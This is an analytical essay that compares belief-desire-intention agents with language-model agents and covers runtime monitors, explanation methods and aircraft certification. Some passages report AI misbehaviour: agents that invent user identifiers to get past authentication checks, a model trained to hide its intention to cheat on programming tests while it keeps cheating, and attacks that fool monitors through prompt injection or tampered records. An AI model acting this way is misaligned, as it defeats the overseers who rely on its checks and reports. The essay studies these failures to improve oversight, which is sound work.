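The proof doesn't show that the drafts are good. The searcher's programmer could read all its plans before the mission, but this model writes a new one during the emergency. If the real cause is a failed coolant pump, the verifier may still accept the hypothesis about the cells, because unbalanced cells are a known failure mode. The program then consistently pursues the wrong repair. Testing the sensors wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the false belief came from the model.

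If the rules for adopting plans accept only familiar kinds of plans, they exclude the unusual ones that were the reason for using a language model. Looser rules accept those plans, but the guarantee covers less.

### A formal vocabulary for mental states

Requiring a language model to write its beliefs and intentions in a formal vocabulary might help keep them consistent. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) defines such a vocabulary, with 22 classes, including belief, desire, intention, plan and justification, and 71 relations between them. Nothing can be both a belief and a desire, but a belief can motivate a desire, and an intention can fulfil a desire and specify a plan.

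They tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4o with a dataset of everyday to-do items and where and when people do them. From 47 suitable tasks they made 13 tests and ran each with and without the vocabulary in the prompt. Nine tests asked the model to find contradictions. In two of these, it found some with the vocabulary that it missed without it. The results of the other seven were the same either way.

In one test, both versions flagged checking into a hotel while at home as a contradiction. Only the version with the vocabulary also flagged "buy new water filters" at work. Zuppiroli and colleagues count this as a success, but people can order water filters from their desks, so it may be a false alarm. That doubt matters a great deal because there were only two improvements in total.

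The other four tests asked the model to describe an agent's reasoning in the vocabulary. In one, a banking app reports that someone called Ghadeh has requested $250. GPT-4o wrote a chain from the notification to a belief, a desire to pay and an intention to pay. Zuppiroli and colleagues consider the chain plausible, and it is easy to follow. The vocabulary did not prevent GPT-4o from making an error, but it did make the error visible. The chain states that the intention triggered the process that produced it, so the intention would have had to exist before it was formed.

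Zuppiroli and colleagues call the experiment a proof of feasibility. They note that the sample is small, that they assessed the results partly by judgement, and that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the vocabulary from the effect of a different prompt. They also deliberately gave the vocabulary no rule against conflicting intentions, so that an agent can hold incompatible intentions before committing to one. The model or another reasoner has to detect the conflict.

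The model's descriptions are also only text, and no program used the intention to pay Ghadeh to decide whether to pay. Zuppiroli and colleagues separately connected the vocabulary to SEMAS, a platform whose rules have a trigger, conditions and a list of actions, much like Gwendolen's plans. In SEMAS, the entries become beliefs that determine which rules run, so they do explain what the agent does.

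### From a written policy to a refused action

Most work on controlling language-model agents ignores their mental states and checks their tool calls. AGENT-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, enforces rules about the order of calls. One policy for the retail agent is that it must confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. For the tool that looks up an order, a developer can write this as follows, slightly simplified:

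```
before( get_order_details(order),
        find_user_id_by_email(email),
        the look-up found a user, and that user owns the order )
```

AGENT-C translates the rule into logic, where ∃ means "there is":

∀t ( get_order_details at t ⇒ ∃t′ ( t′ < t ∧ find_user_id_by_email at t′ ∧ C ) )

This means that whenever the agent looks up an order, it has already looked up a user by email, and that look-up found the order's owner (condition C).

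Even this simple translation changes the policy. The original covers every task, but the formula covers only one tool, so the developer needs more rules for the other tools. The original also allows identification by name and postcode, which the formula omits. Most importantly, the formula replaces "confirm the identity" with "find an account with this email address", so a stranger who knows the address satisfies it.

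When the model proposes a call, AGENT-C decides what to do with it before anything happens:

1. It reads the name of the tool and the arguments, and fetches any facts the rule needs, such as who owns the order.
2. It adds the proposed call to the record of calls so far.
3. It passes the record and the rules to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.
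4. If some continuation of the record could still satisfy the rules, AGENT-C lets the call through.
5. If none could, it discards the call and has the model generate another. After a fixed number of failures, it gives the model an error message instead.

With a model whose weights are public, AGENT-C can discard just the faulty call and continue from there. Companies that sell access to their models don't expose enough detail for this, so AGENT-C has to resend the whole prompt to those models.

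A rule can also require something to happen later, for instance that the agent close every file it opens. As is usual with "eventually" (◇) rules, no call can break this one while the run continues, because the agent could still close the file. AGENT-C therefore never refuses a call because of this rule. It checks the rule when the model tries to finish, and records an error if a file is still open.

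Kamath and colleagues tested AGENT-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, with 115 for a retailer and 50 for an airline. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it and obeys the policy throughout. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B is a smaller model with public weights.

| Model and tasks | Obeyed the policy without AGENT-C | Succeeded without AGENT-C | Succeeded with AGENT-C |
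|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

With AGENT-C, every model obeyed the policy in every task. This is almost guaranteed by design, because the solver blocks any call that breaks the encoded rules. Success rates also rose, which is more informative because a system that only blocked calls could easily have lowered them. Part of the rise comes from counting a task as a failure when an unrestricted agent completed it by breaking a rule.

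For each setting, the team also wrote 17 tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful sequence of actions in 5 of the 17 retail tasks without AGENT-C and in none with it. The checks lengthened ordinary tasks for Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds on average.

Dantas and colleagues report a much worse result from another study on τ-bench. A monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents invented user identifiers to get past the authentication check or found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". AGENT-C's rule for looking up orders would stop an invented identifier because it checks the identifier against the owner in the database. AGENT-C also has the model find a permitted action instead of leaving it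 with no way to continue. Both features probably help, but the two studies are too different to show how much.

Writing the rules correctly may be harder than enforcing them. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its translations were well-formed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the policy document, and an agent using them did exactly as well as with the handwritten rules, though this was a single short policy. A well-formed formula with the wrong meaning is dangerous because the solver enforces it without raising an error, so people may believe the intended policy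 is in force.

### Rules that depend on what happened before

Checking a rule about past events requires a reliable record of them. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) investigated whether two existing test collections contain such a record. They replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, a monitor for temporal logic, without running any agents. One collection, AgentDojo, contains runs in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. In the other, STAC, each attack is a chain of harmless-looking tool calls that ends in a harmful one.

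They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a certain kind of risky action. With ◆ for "at some earlier moment", the first is

□∀a ( destructive(a) ⇒ ◆ approved(a) )

The other four cover switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and operating or configuring devices. The rules flagged 347 of the 483 STAC chains (71.8%) and 1,354 of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In about half of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, early enough to intervene.

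The false alarms occur because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval. The user states the task once and the agent does the rest, so the user has no chance to approve anything. The condition on the right of the arrow is therefore never true, and the rule flags everything destructive. A list of forbidden words would have produced the same results. On banking tasks, where the agent's job is to pay people, the five rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks but also 79.2% of the harmless runs.

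A rule works better when it uses information that the runs do contain. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. One run sends the money to a supplier who appears in the past transactions, while the other sends it to an account that appears only in a malicious email. The last call alone isn't enough to tell the runs apart, but a rule that flags a payment only when the recipient doesn't appear in earlier account data can distinguish them. Compared with flagging every payment, this rule reduced the false alarm rate on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%.

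But an attacker can tamper with the record. When Kekatos and colleagues added one line that made the attacker's account look like an entry in the account data, the rule stopped flagging 94% of the banking runs it had caught. They then changed the rule to trust only recipients returned by a look-up the agent itself had requested. The planted line no longer worked in any run, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. An attacker who controls the database could still defeat the rule.

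Approvals raise the same problem of trust. To enforce rules about customer confirmation, Kamath and colleagues gave their agents a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the customer's approval. Because the agent calls this tool itself, it can record an approval the customer never gave. Ferrando (2026) argues more generally, in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. A button that only the customer can press would provide better evidence.

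Ferrando also sets out what is needed for a refusal to prevent harm. Every action must pass through a point where a program can block it, so the guarantee fails if a developer forgets to connect even one tool. The program must decide on actions one at a time, so that the record is up to date, and it must block the action if the check fails or crashes.

The monitor must also distinguish attempted actions from those that take effect. For example, an agent that repairs computer systems might have a rule never to request an unapproved repair. If it requests one and the monitor blocks it, the system is unchanged, but the agent has still broken the rule. A monitor that blocks everything after a violation would then block even approved repairs. Ferrando recommends checking only whether the current request is permissible, given what has taken effect so far.

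### Rules without goals

None of these checks compares an action with the agent's goal. Dantas and colleagues define a safe plan as one whose actions and states satisfy a temporal formula, and the definition doesn't include a goal. An agent that authenticates a customer and then reads through all their old orders for no reason satisfies AGENT-C's rule. Reading the orders violates warrant because it serves no goal, but AGENT-C has no record of a goal to check it against. The success rates on τ-bench come from a tester outside the agent that has the right outcome for each task, and an agent in use has no such tester.

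Future test collections may have the same gap. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve pieces of information to record for every action, including the time, the recipient, the approval and the state before and after. The list doesn't include the goal the action serves. A developer could add it. If a component like Nowaczyk's goal manager supplied the goal, a monitor could check whether the action belonged to an adopted plan, but if the model supplied it, the monitor would be relying on the model's own account of its goal.

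One system in the survey, LlamaFirewall, does look for changed goals. Meta uses it in production. One of its components examines the model's written reasoning for signs that the model is no longer working for the user. This component and LlamaFirewall's other defences together cut the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark by 90%, to 1.75%. The component can find a changed goal only if it leaves traces in the reasoning.

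The survey rates the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very low certainty, usually because each claim rests on one or two studies in a narrow domain. It also finds that the guarantees of runtime monitors cover single actions or short sequences, not whole tasks.

### Asking the model

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning can leave out what the model is about to do, so it may not be a complete list of the model's intentions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model learned to keep such intentions out of its reasoning, but often went on cheating. The researchers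 therefore advise developers against putting strong training pressure on a model's reasoning.

The searcher executes only what is on its intention stack, so it could not take an unrecorded step. A language model can act without writing down its reason, and training can unintentionally widen the gap between the reasons it records and what it does.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that Anthropic ran in 2025 to test whether models can detect their own internal states. The experimenters add a pattern of numbers representing a concept to the model's internal activity, then ask whether the model notices anything unusual. In control trials they add nothing. The detection rate is how often the model reports an added concept when there is one, and the false-alarm rate is how often it reports one in control trials.

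Anthropic's released models gave essentially no false alarms, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the most concepts. Versions trained to refuse less, with less emphasis on honesty and harmlessness, sometimes gave many false alarms. Models trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants scored no better than zero after the experimenters subtracted false alarms from correct answers. The ability therefore seems to depend heavily on a model's training.

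A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), tested 500 concepts. The language model detected 242 of them in at least 32% of trials. A simple statistical model using only the added pattern of numbers accounted for 44.4% of the variation in detection. Whether the language model notices a concept therefore depends in large part on which pattern the experimenters add.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment with the open models Qwen and Llama. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 control trials and Llama gave none in 50, but with so few trials the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. The models often detected a change but named the wrong concept, and apples were a common guess. Internal activity showed stronger signs of detection than the models' answers did, so a model may register a change internally but still answer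 "no".

In these experiments, as with Konolige's reasoners of limited power, a "yes" is more reliable than a "no". But a successful look-up in a goal base also returns the goal itself, whereas a model that detects something unusual and guesses "apple" can't identify what it detected. The experiments also concern concepts that researchers had just inserted, so they leave open whether a model can report a goal it acquired gradually in training, which is what someone worried about its motives would want to know.

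In a lifter with a language model, the goal store entry `free(human)` determines which plans the surrounding program accepts and when that program stops, which anyone can confirm by reading the code. The entry doesn't show why the model drafted one plan rather than another. The model can give a reason, but that reason is another output of the same network, so people would have to test it against the model's behaviour before relying on it.

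## Explanations drawn from the agent's beliefs and goals

A language model can give a reason for an action that played no part in producing it. The case for BDI agents is that their explanations don't have this problem. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent computes each decision from its stored beliefs, goals and plans.
2. People can read and understand these records.
3. So anyone who cites the records behind a decision gives the real reason for it.

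*Debugging is explaining* (Hindriks, 2012) presents a debugging method for agents that derive their actions from their beliefs and goals. When such an agent behaves unexpectedly, a programmer can trace the behaviour back to the beliefs and goals that produced it. This explains only why the agent decided as it did, and its beliefs may still be false.

### Whether a stored goal is a goal

Drew McDermott warned in 1976 that programmers fool themselves when they name part of a program GOAL or UNDERSTAND, because the name doesn't show what that part does. He suggested using a meaningless name such as G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that the part represented a goal or understood anything.

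One can try this on a robot from the Gwendolen tutorials, which is simpler than the lifter. It starts with the goal `holding(rubble)` and the belief that there may be rubble at (1,1), (3,3) or (5,5). Only (5,5) has any. These are its main plans:

```
+!holding(rubble) : { B possible_rubble(X,Y), ~B no_rubble(X,Y) } ← move_to(X,Y)
+at(X,Y)          : { ~B rubble(X,Y) }                            ← +no_rubble(X,Y)
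+rubble(X,Y)      : { B at(X,Y) }                                 ← lift_rubble
```

If someone renamed `holding(rubble)` to `g34` throughout the program, including in the belief that satisfies the goal, the entry would still make the robot look for a plan. It would remain after a plan that didn't achieve it and disappear once the robot had the matching belief. Deleting the entry before the run would leave the robot where it was. So the reply to McDermott is that an entry is a goal if it causes behaviour the way a goal does, and anyone can check this by changing the entry and running the program again.

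The same check can show that a goal did not cause a particular action. If the robot lost its goal on arriving at (5,5), it would still lift the rubble, because seeing rubble triggers the third plan, and that plan's guard doesn't include the goal. The goal explains why the robot went to that square, but the explanation "it lifted the rubble because it wanted to hold some" is false. Adding `G holding(rubble)` to the guard would make that explanation true.

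### One answer from a logged run

To explain a past action, a program needs a record of the run that it can search backwards. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, added one to Gwendolen. The log records each intention the agent creates or selects, each guard that succeeds, each plan it chooses and each action it takes. The agent switches between intentions, so each has a number to keep the explainer from connecting an action with a plan from a different intention.

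When a user asks why the robot performed an action, the explainer looks for the most recent choice of a plan that contained the action. It then reports the guard that held and the event that triggered the plan. The user can ask the same question about any belief or goal in the answer. For the tutorial robot, the rules give the first four answers below:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the robot lift the rubble? | It chose a plan with that step, because it believed it was at (5,5) and had just come to believe there was rubble there |
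| Why did it believe it was at (5,5)? | It perceived this |
| Why did it move to (5,5)? | It had the goal of holding rubble, believed there might be some at (5,5), and had no belief that there was none |
| Why did it have that goal? | It had it from the start |
| Why didn't it move to (3,3) instead? | It believed there was no rubble at (3,3), so the plan didn't apply to that square |

The first answer correctly leaves out the goal. The last answer needs another rule, because Koeman and colleagues left why-not questions to later work. Winikoff (2017) had already given one for the related language AgentSpeak in *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions*. An agent may not have taken a step because the guard of the plan containing it was false, because an earlier plan on the list succeeded, or because the plan failed before reaching that step. The agent chose a plan because the plan's guard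 was true and every earlier plan for the same event either didn't apply or had failed.

Winikoff derives these rules from the general principle that an action is explained by an earlier point at which the agent could have gone another way and would then not have performed the action. Most actions have many such points, so the explainer gives the nearest one and lets the programmer ask again, which Winikoff compares to talking with a young child.

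For users who don't program, Koeman and colleagues add a dictionary that turns entries into English. A programmer has to write the dictionary, so McDermott's problem can recur. The dictionary could translate `no_rubble(3,3)` as "there is no rubble at (3,3)" or as "the robot noticed no rubble at (3,3)". Only the second is accurate, because the robot adds this belief whenever it reaches a square and has no belief that rubble is there.

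Koeman and colleagues also produced explanations for a program that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig. Its developers thought the explanations would be useful to the expert operators, but the prototype was not formally evaluated.

### Finding where two views of a run diverge

A person who asks why a robot did something usually agrees with most of its reasoning and has trouble with one step. Dennis and Oren designed a dialogue for finding that step. Each participant has a version of the run, consisting of the plans, their priorities, the agent's beliefs and what it perceived at each moment. One asks why the agent did or didn't do something. The other answers with a plan, then with the beliefs that made the plan apply, and then with whatever produced those beliefs. At each stage, the questioner can accept the answer, question it or offer an alternative. *AgentSpeaX*,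 a recent proposal for explaining agents, lists this dialogue among the main earlier approaches.

In one example, a Mars rover stops at a waypoint instead of going on to drill for a sample, and the human asks why it didn't move. They agree that the rover was at the waypoint and had the goal of reaching the drilling site, but the human believes the terrain was safe. The rover replies that from step 15 it no longer perceived the terrain as safe. In another example, a robot inspects barrels when the human expected it to inspect a wall. They agree on all the beliefs, and the dialogue ends when the human says the wall had priority, but the robot's program gives both tasks the same priority.

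Dennis and Oren proved three main results:

- A participant who has to respond always has a permitted reply.
- Every dialogue ends. Participants can't repeat a move, and tracing a belief to its cause takes them back to an earlier moment, so they eventually reach the start of the run.
- If the two versions contain different actions at some moment, there is a dialogue that leads to the source of the difference: a plan that only one of them has, a different order of priority, or a different perception.

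The third result doesn't guarantee that every dialogue will succeed, so Dennis and Oren also propose a strategy in which participants question only what they disagree with. They call their upper limit on the length of a dialogue polynomial, but the formula is gᵀᵏ for g conditions in each guard, k plans and T steps, which grows exponentially with the number of plans and the length of the run. With two conditions, three plans and ten steps, the limit already exceeds a billion. Actual dialogues can be much shorter. The published examples are, but Dennis and Oren chose them from many examples because they made intuitive sense.

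The proofs also assume that both participants apply the rules of the language correctly. A person who has overlooked a plan that applies doesn't fit this assumption, and such oversights must be a common reason people are puzzled by a robot. In the tests, a second program played the human.

*AgentSpeaX* objects that methods like this one use extra machinery that runs beside the agent, and argues that explanations should come directly from the agent's execution. This matters for the interpretability argument because an explainer with its own copy of the rules can have its own errors. The dialogue uses a simplified language without separate goals or multi-action plans, so someone would have to translate a Gwendolen agent's program and log before the dialogue could explain its decisions. A translation error could give a clear explanation of a decision the agent never made.

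### Where perception takes over

If a person who could see the trapped human had this dialogue with the searcher whose sensor is dead, they would trace their disagreement to a perception rather than to the plans. The dialogue couldn't determine which of them was right about the human.

In many robots, a neural network turns camera images into the beliefs that the agent reasons with. If the network mistakes a person for debris, the agent can correctly explain that it drove on because it had no belief that anyone was there. But it can't explain the mistake, because the network has no beliefs or rules to cite. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* accepts this limit and restricts learned components to narrow functions such as recognising objects. In its example, a rover in a nuclear waste store turns away from waypoint B because it believes an obstacle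 is in the way. The rover could give this reason and show the operator the image. The image wouldn't explain how the network classified it, but the operator could use it to check whether the obstacle is real.

### Preferences and shorter answers

An agent's beliefs and goals often leave several options open. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues therefore add "valuings", meaning preferences between options, which people also cite when they explain themselves. In their example, an agent can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, better coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop if it has money.

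Suppose the agent fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen, although it has money and could have borrowed a card. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, works out the full answer to "why did you get your own card?", which has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in the office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
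- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question is "why your own card instead of a colleague's?", only two parts of the explanation remain: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. The method drops everything that would have been the same either way, such as the wish for kitchen coffee. In 1,000 randomly generated plan structures, full explanations grew with the size of the problem, but the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once full explanations had more than ten parts. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari answer the same type of question for AgentSpeak, using a log of the run and the plans' triggers and guards.

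McDermott's test matters more for the preferences than for the goals, because Winikoff's method, in its basic form, infers preferences from the agent's choice. If kitchen and shop coffee were both available and the agent chose the kitchen, the method concludes that it preferred the kitchen. But a Gwendolen agent's choice may depend only on the order in which someone typed the plans, in which case "I preferred it" would be false. Winikoff notes that programmers can add the effects of each option on what the agent values, but the explanation is true only if the agent uses those values to choose.

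### What people say they want

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked when a robot should explain itself and what it should say. Their 33 volunteers came from universities, and 70% were aged 25 to 34. Each volunteer responded to at least three of six scenarios in which a kitchen robot does something unexpected, for a total of 120 responses. In one scenario, the user asks the robot to load the cups on the table into the dishwasher, and it drives to the dishwasher first.

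The more surprised participants were, the more often they wanted an explanation. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). If Wang and colleagues entered the ratings as 1 to 5, the chance of wanting an explanation under their model is about 42% for someone who was not at all surprised and 71% for someone one point higher. They describe the effect as being more than three times as likely to want one, which confuses odds with probabilities. The interval may also be too narrow, since the same people gave several of the responses.

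Participants then rated six explanations of each action from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful):

| What the explanation contains | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| The facts that led to the action | 4.38 |
| Those facts and a further, redundant action | 4.06 |
| A long list of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| A long list of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

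The low rating for goals is surprising, because *An Abstract Architecture* cites two earlier studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mention what an action is for. The kitchen users may have rated goals low because they had set the goal themselves and learned nothing from hearing it again. The researchers who ran the 38-participant study also suspected that people had liked those explanations because they were longer and more detailed. Winikoff and Sidorenko, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, likewise found evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short. Their participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings.

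Winikoff's 2026 study also measured how explanations affected the people who received them. Winikoff recruited adults online and randomly assigned them to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. They read three scenarios about a robot that makes pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing 30 people who failed attention checks and 27 whose answers to two sets of questions about trust were inconsistent.

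When participants saw both kinds of explanation side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and showed no clear preference in the remaining two. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation gave the reason the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants hadn't been wondering about tossing.

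Trust followed a different pattern, with the highest medians for contrastive explanations and the lowest for full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, 3.33 and 3.5 with no explanation, and 3 to 3.2 with full explanations. The difference between contrastive and full explanations was statistically significant for both systems, though only just for the drone (p = 0.042). Neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none.

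These results don't justify hiding the reasons. The systems in these scenarios were trustworthy, so higher trust was appropriate. A good explanation of a bad decision should lower trust, and this study can't show whether contrastive explanations would do that or would raise trust whatever the system did.

### What helps people correct or predict the agent

Participants in the kitchen, pancake and drone studies rated usefulness, trust and their own understanding. The results don't show whether they could predict what the robot would do next or find a fault in it. Winikoff found that contrastive explanations scored better on understanding in one of six scenarios, but six tests at the usual significance threshold have about a one in four chance of producing at least one such result by luck.

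Better evidence on correcting programs comes from ordinary software. Ko and Myers built the Whyline, a tool that lets programmers ask why something did or didn't happen when a program ran. According to Winikoff's 2017 paper, it cut debugging time by a factor of eight for programmers using Alice, a teaching language. In a test with Java, novices with the tool were about twice as fast as more experienced programmers without it.

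Winikoff shows how the same kind of questioning could work for a BDI agent, using a robot that has to deliver a red, a yellow and then a blue block. While already holding one blue block, the robot tries to pick up another and fails. The programmer asks why it tried. The answer includes the guard of the chosen plan, which required, among other things, that the robot not be holding block b2, the one it was trying to pick up. The programmer asks why the robot believed it wasn't holding b2, and learns that this had been true since the start of the run. This shows that the guard is faulty, because it should have required the robot to be holding no block at all. The example is a demonstration by the method's designer, not a test with programmers, but it shows how a true reason can help a programmer find a fault that a plausible story about wanting the blue block wouldn't have revealed.

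Explanations can also help people judge who is at fault. Winikoff cites a study of autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues that compared contrastive explanations with ordinary "why" explanations. The contrastive ones made people significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss, but didn't improve their understanding.

Asking an agent what it would do is a more direct way to predict its behaviour than asking it to explain what it did. *An Abstract Architecture* proposes letting an inspector ask the nuclear rover "why can't you go to waypoint X?" The agent would do a dry run of the instruction, find that no plan for it can go ahead, and report that the waypoint is too close to a storage drum. The inspector would learn how the rover applies a safety rule without putting the rover in danger. This requires changing the agent's reasoning cycle so that it can consider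 an instruction without acting on it, and the proposal has not yet led to a working system.

One could also try to predict an agent's actions by reading its rules, but there may be too many. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (2014), Muehlhauser asked whether 100,000 logical rules would be more transparent than a statistical model with 100,000 nodes. Fisher, who works on verifying such agents, replied that high-level rules stay relatively transparent as their number grows, but methods of proof and analysis don't scale so well. He also hoped that a symbolic language could express the same content in 1,000 rules, or even 100.

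Fisher's answer is convincing for explaining past actions, because the explainer needs only the few rules the agent used, and each rule is as easy to read in a large library as in a small one. It is less convincing for prediction, which depends on how the rules combine. Winikoff and Cranefield's path counts show that even a program short enough to read in an afternoon can have trillions of paths.

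Fisher therefore wants to keep the agent as small as possible and leave planning to separate modules, which give it options to choose from. This keeps the agent's rules readable, but some of the reasons for its actions are then in the planning modules. If a planner offers the lifter two routes, the lifter can explain why it took the shorter one, but not why the planner never offered a third.

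## The case that such agents are easier to govern

An agent is governable to the extent that people other than its programmers can set limits on it in advance, see whether it keeps to them, correct or stop it, and establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. This takes more than explanations, which help people understand decisions the agent has already made. Explicit goals and checkable decisions help with all four tasks, but to different degrees.

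### Limits, oversight, correction and responsibility

A regulator that approves an aircraft usually assumes that the pilot will try to keep it safe, because nobody can inspect a pilot's intentions. Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013) that if an agent's goals are explicit, engineers can check whether it will try to keep the aircraft safe. Engineers can write a limit as a formula and use a model checker to test whether the agent obeys it before the agent flies.

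Once the agent is in use, an overseer can consult its records. If the lifter drove away from a collapsed wall, the records, unlike a video, would show whether it believed the human was free, had heard a siren or had dropped its goal for no reason.

Correcting the agent should be easy too, since deleting the goal `free(human)` stops the lifter from choosing plans for it. But plans triggered by new beliefs would still run, and the programmer has to provide a way to delete the goal. It may also be unclear when the agent should obey. In *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher describe a car driving itself in a convoy when its driver asks for control back. The car works out that handing over would probably cause an accident. People must decide whether it should refuse, and with an explicit agent they can do so beforehand, write their decision as a plan and check that the car follows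 it.

On responsibility, Fisher, Dennis and Webster want to separate harm that an agent knowingly causes from harm it causes by mistake. They propose that every agent satisfy

B(f ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬I f

which reads: if the agent believes that achieving f will lead to something bad, it does not intend f. An agent that obeys this rule can still do damage, but only because its beliefs were wrong or incomplete, and in that case Fisher, Dennis and Webster call it "innocent".

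The searcher with the dead sensor has no beliefs about harm, so it is innocent in this sense when it leaves someone under the rubble. Courts also ask what a person should have known. For a robot, that question applies to the people who chose its sensors and decided which consequences it would have beliefs about. An investigator can use its records to trace the failure from the plans to the sensor, and then to whoever supplied or maintained it, but the records don't establish who is to blame.

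### An unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air

British guidance requires unmanned aircraft to meet at least the same safety standards as manned ones. Human pilots have to follow the Rules of the Air, a document of about 15,000 words. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues therefore wrote a Gwendolen agent to take the pilot's place and checked it against three of these rules. The agent taxis, takes off, navigates, avoids other aircraft and lands. It had 36 plans in its first version and 44 in the published one.

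One of the rules covers two aircraft that approach each other roughly head-on and are in danger of colliding. Each must turn right. The formula for the agent is

□( B approaching ⇒ B direction(right) )

Under the formula, whenever the agent believes that something is approaching, it also believes that its direction is to the right. The formula omits the words "roughly" and "danger" because a simulated sensor unit decides when to raise the alert. It also omits the other pilot's duty to turn. AJPF proved the formula for alerts arriving at any time.

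Another rule requires an aircraft near an aerodrome to make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise. If another aircraft approaches head-on there, the two rules conflict, and the agent gives priority to avoiding the collision. When Webster and colleagues removed this priority as a test, the checker found the resulting fault, in which the aircraft would start turning right to avoid the other one and then turn left to navigate.

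A good pilot sometimes breaks the head-on rule. If the other aircraft drops its left wing, it is about to turn left, and turning right would lead into its path. Webster and colleagues added plans for this case and replaced the single formula with three, one for each case where the other aircraft intends to turn right, intends to turn left or has an unknown intention. The agent satisfied all three. Webster and colleagues argue that the exception doesn't conflict with the Rules of the Air, because pilots always interpret those rules with judgement. But the new formulas depart from the written rule, so a regulator would have to approve the exception as well as the proof.

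In a larger study, Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, listed 23 properties. Some came from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about good airmanship, such as checking the fuel before taxiing. The head-on rule now became

□( B intruder ⇒ ◇B flight_phase(emergency_avoid) )

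The agent no longer chooses a direction. It switches to an emergency phase, and other parts of the aircraft do the rest:

| What the rule requires | What provides it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the other aircraft | Detection sensor | Assumed |
| Deciding to avoid it | Agent | Proved |
| Choosing a route to the right | Route planner | Assumed |
| Flying that route | Flight control system | Assumed |
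| Doing so in time | Nothing in the formula, because ◇ sets no deadline | Not covered |

The same formula also stands for two rules requiring the commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision and not to fly dangerously close to other aircraft. Webster and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the agent can do nothing else to avoid a collision. This justification is reasonable for the agent, but it means most of what these rules demand depends on the other components.

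Checking a rule against flying within 500 feet of anyone requires actual distances, so Webster and colleagues modelled two aircraft flying towards each other at constant altitude. They used AJPF to check about 1,000 sensor ranges between 16,700 and 20,000 feet, and the agent never came within 500 feet of the other aircraft. With the longest range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in this model but 820 feet in a detailed flight simulator. The model had let the aircraft change heading instantly. With a realistic turning rate, the model's closest approach fell to 929 feet, and the rule still held when they checked it again.

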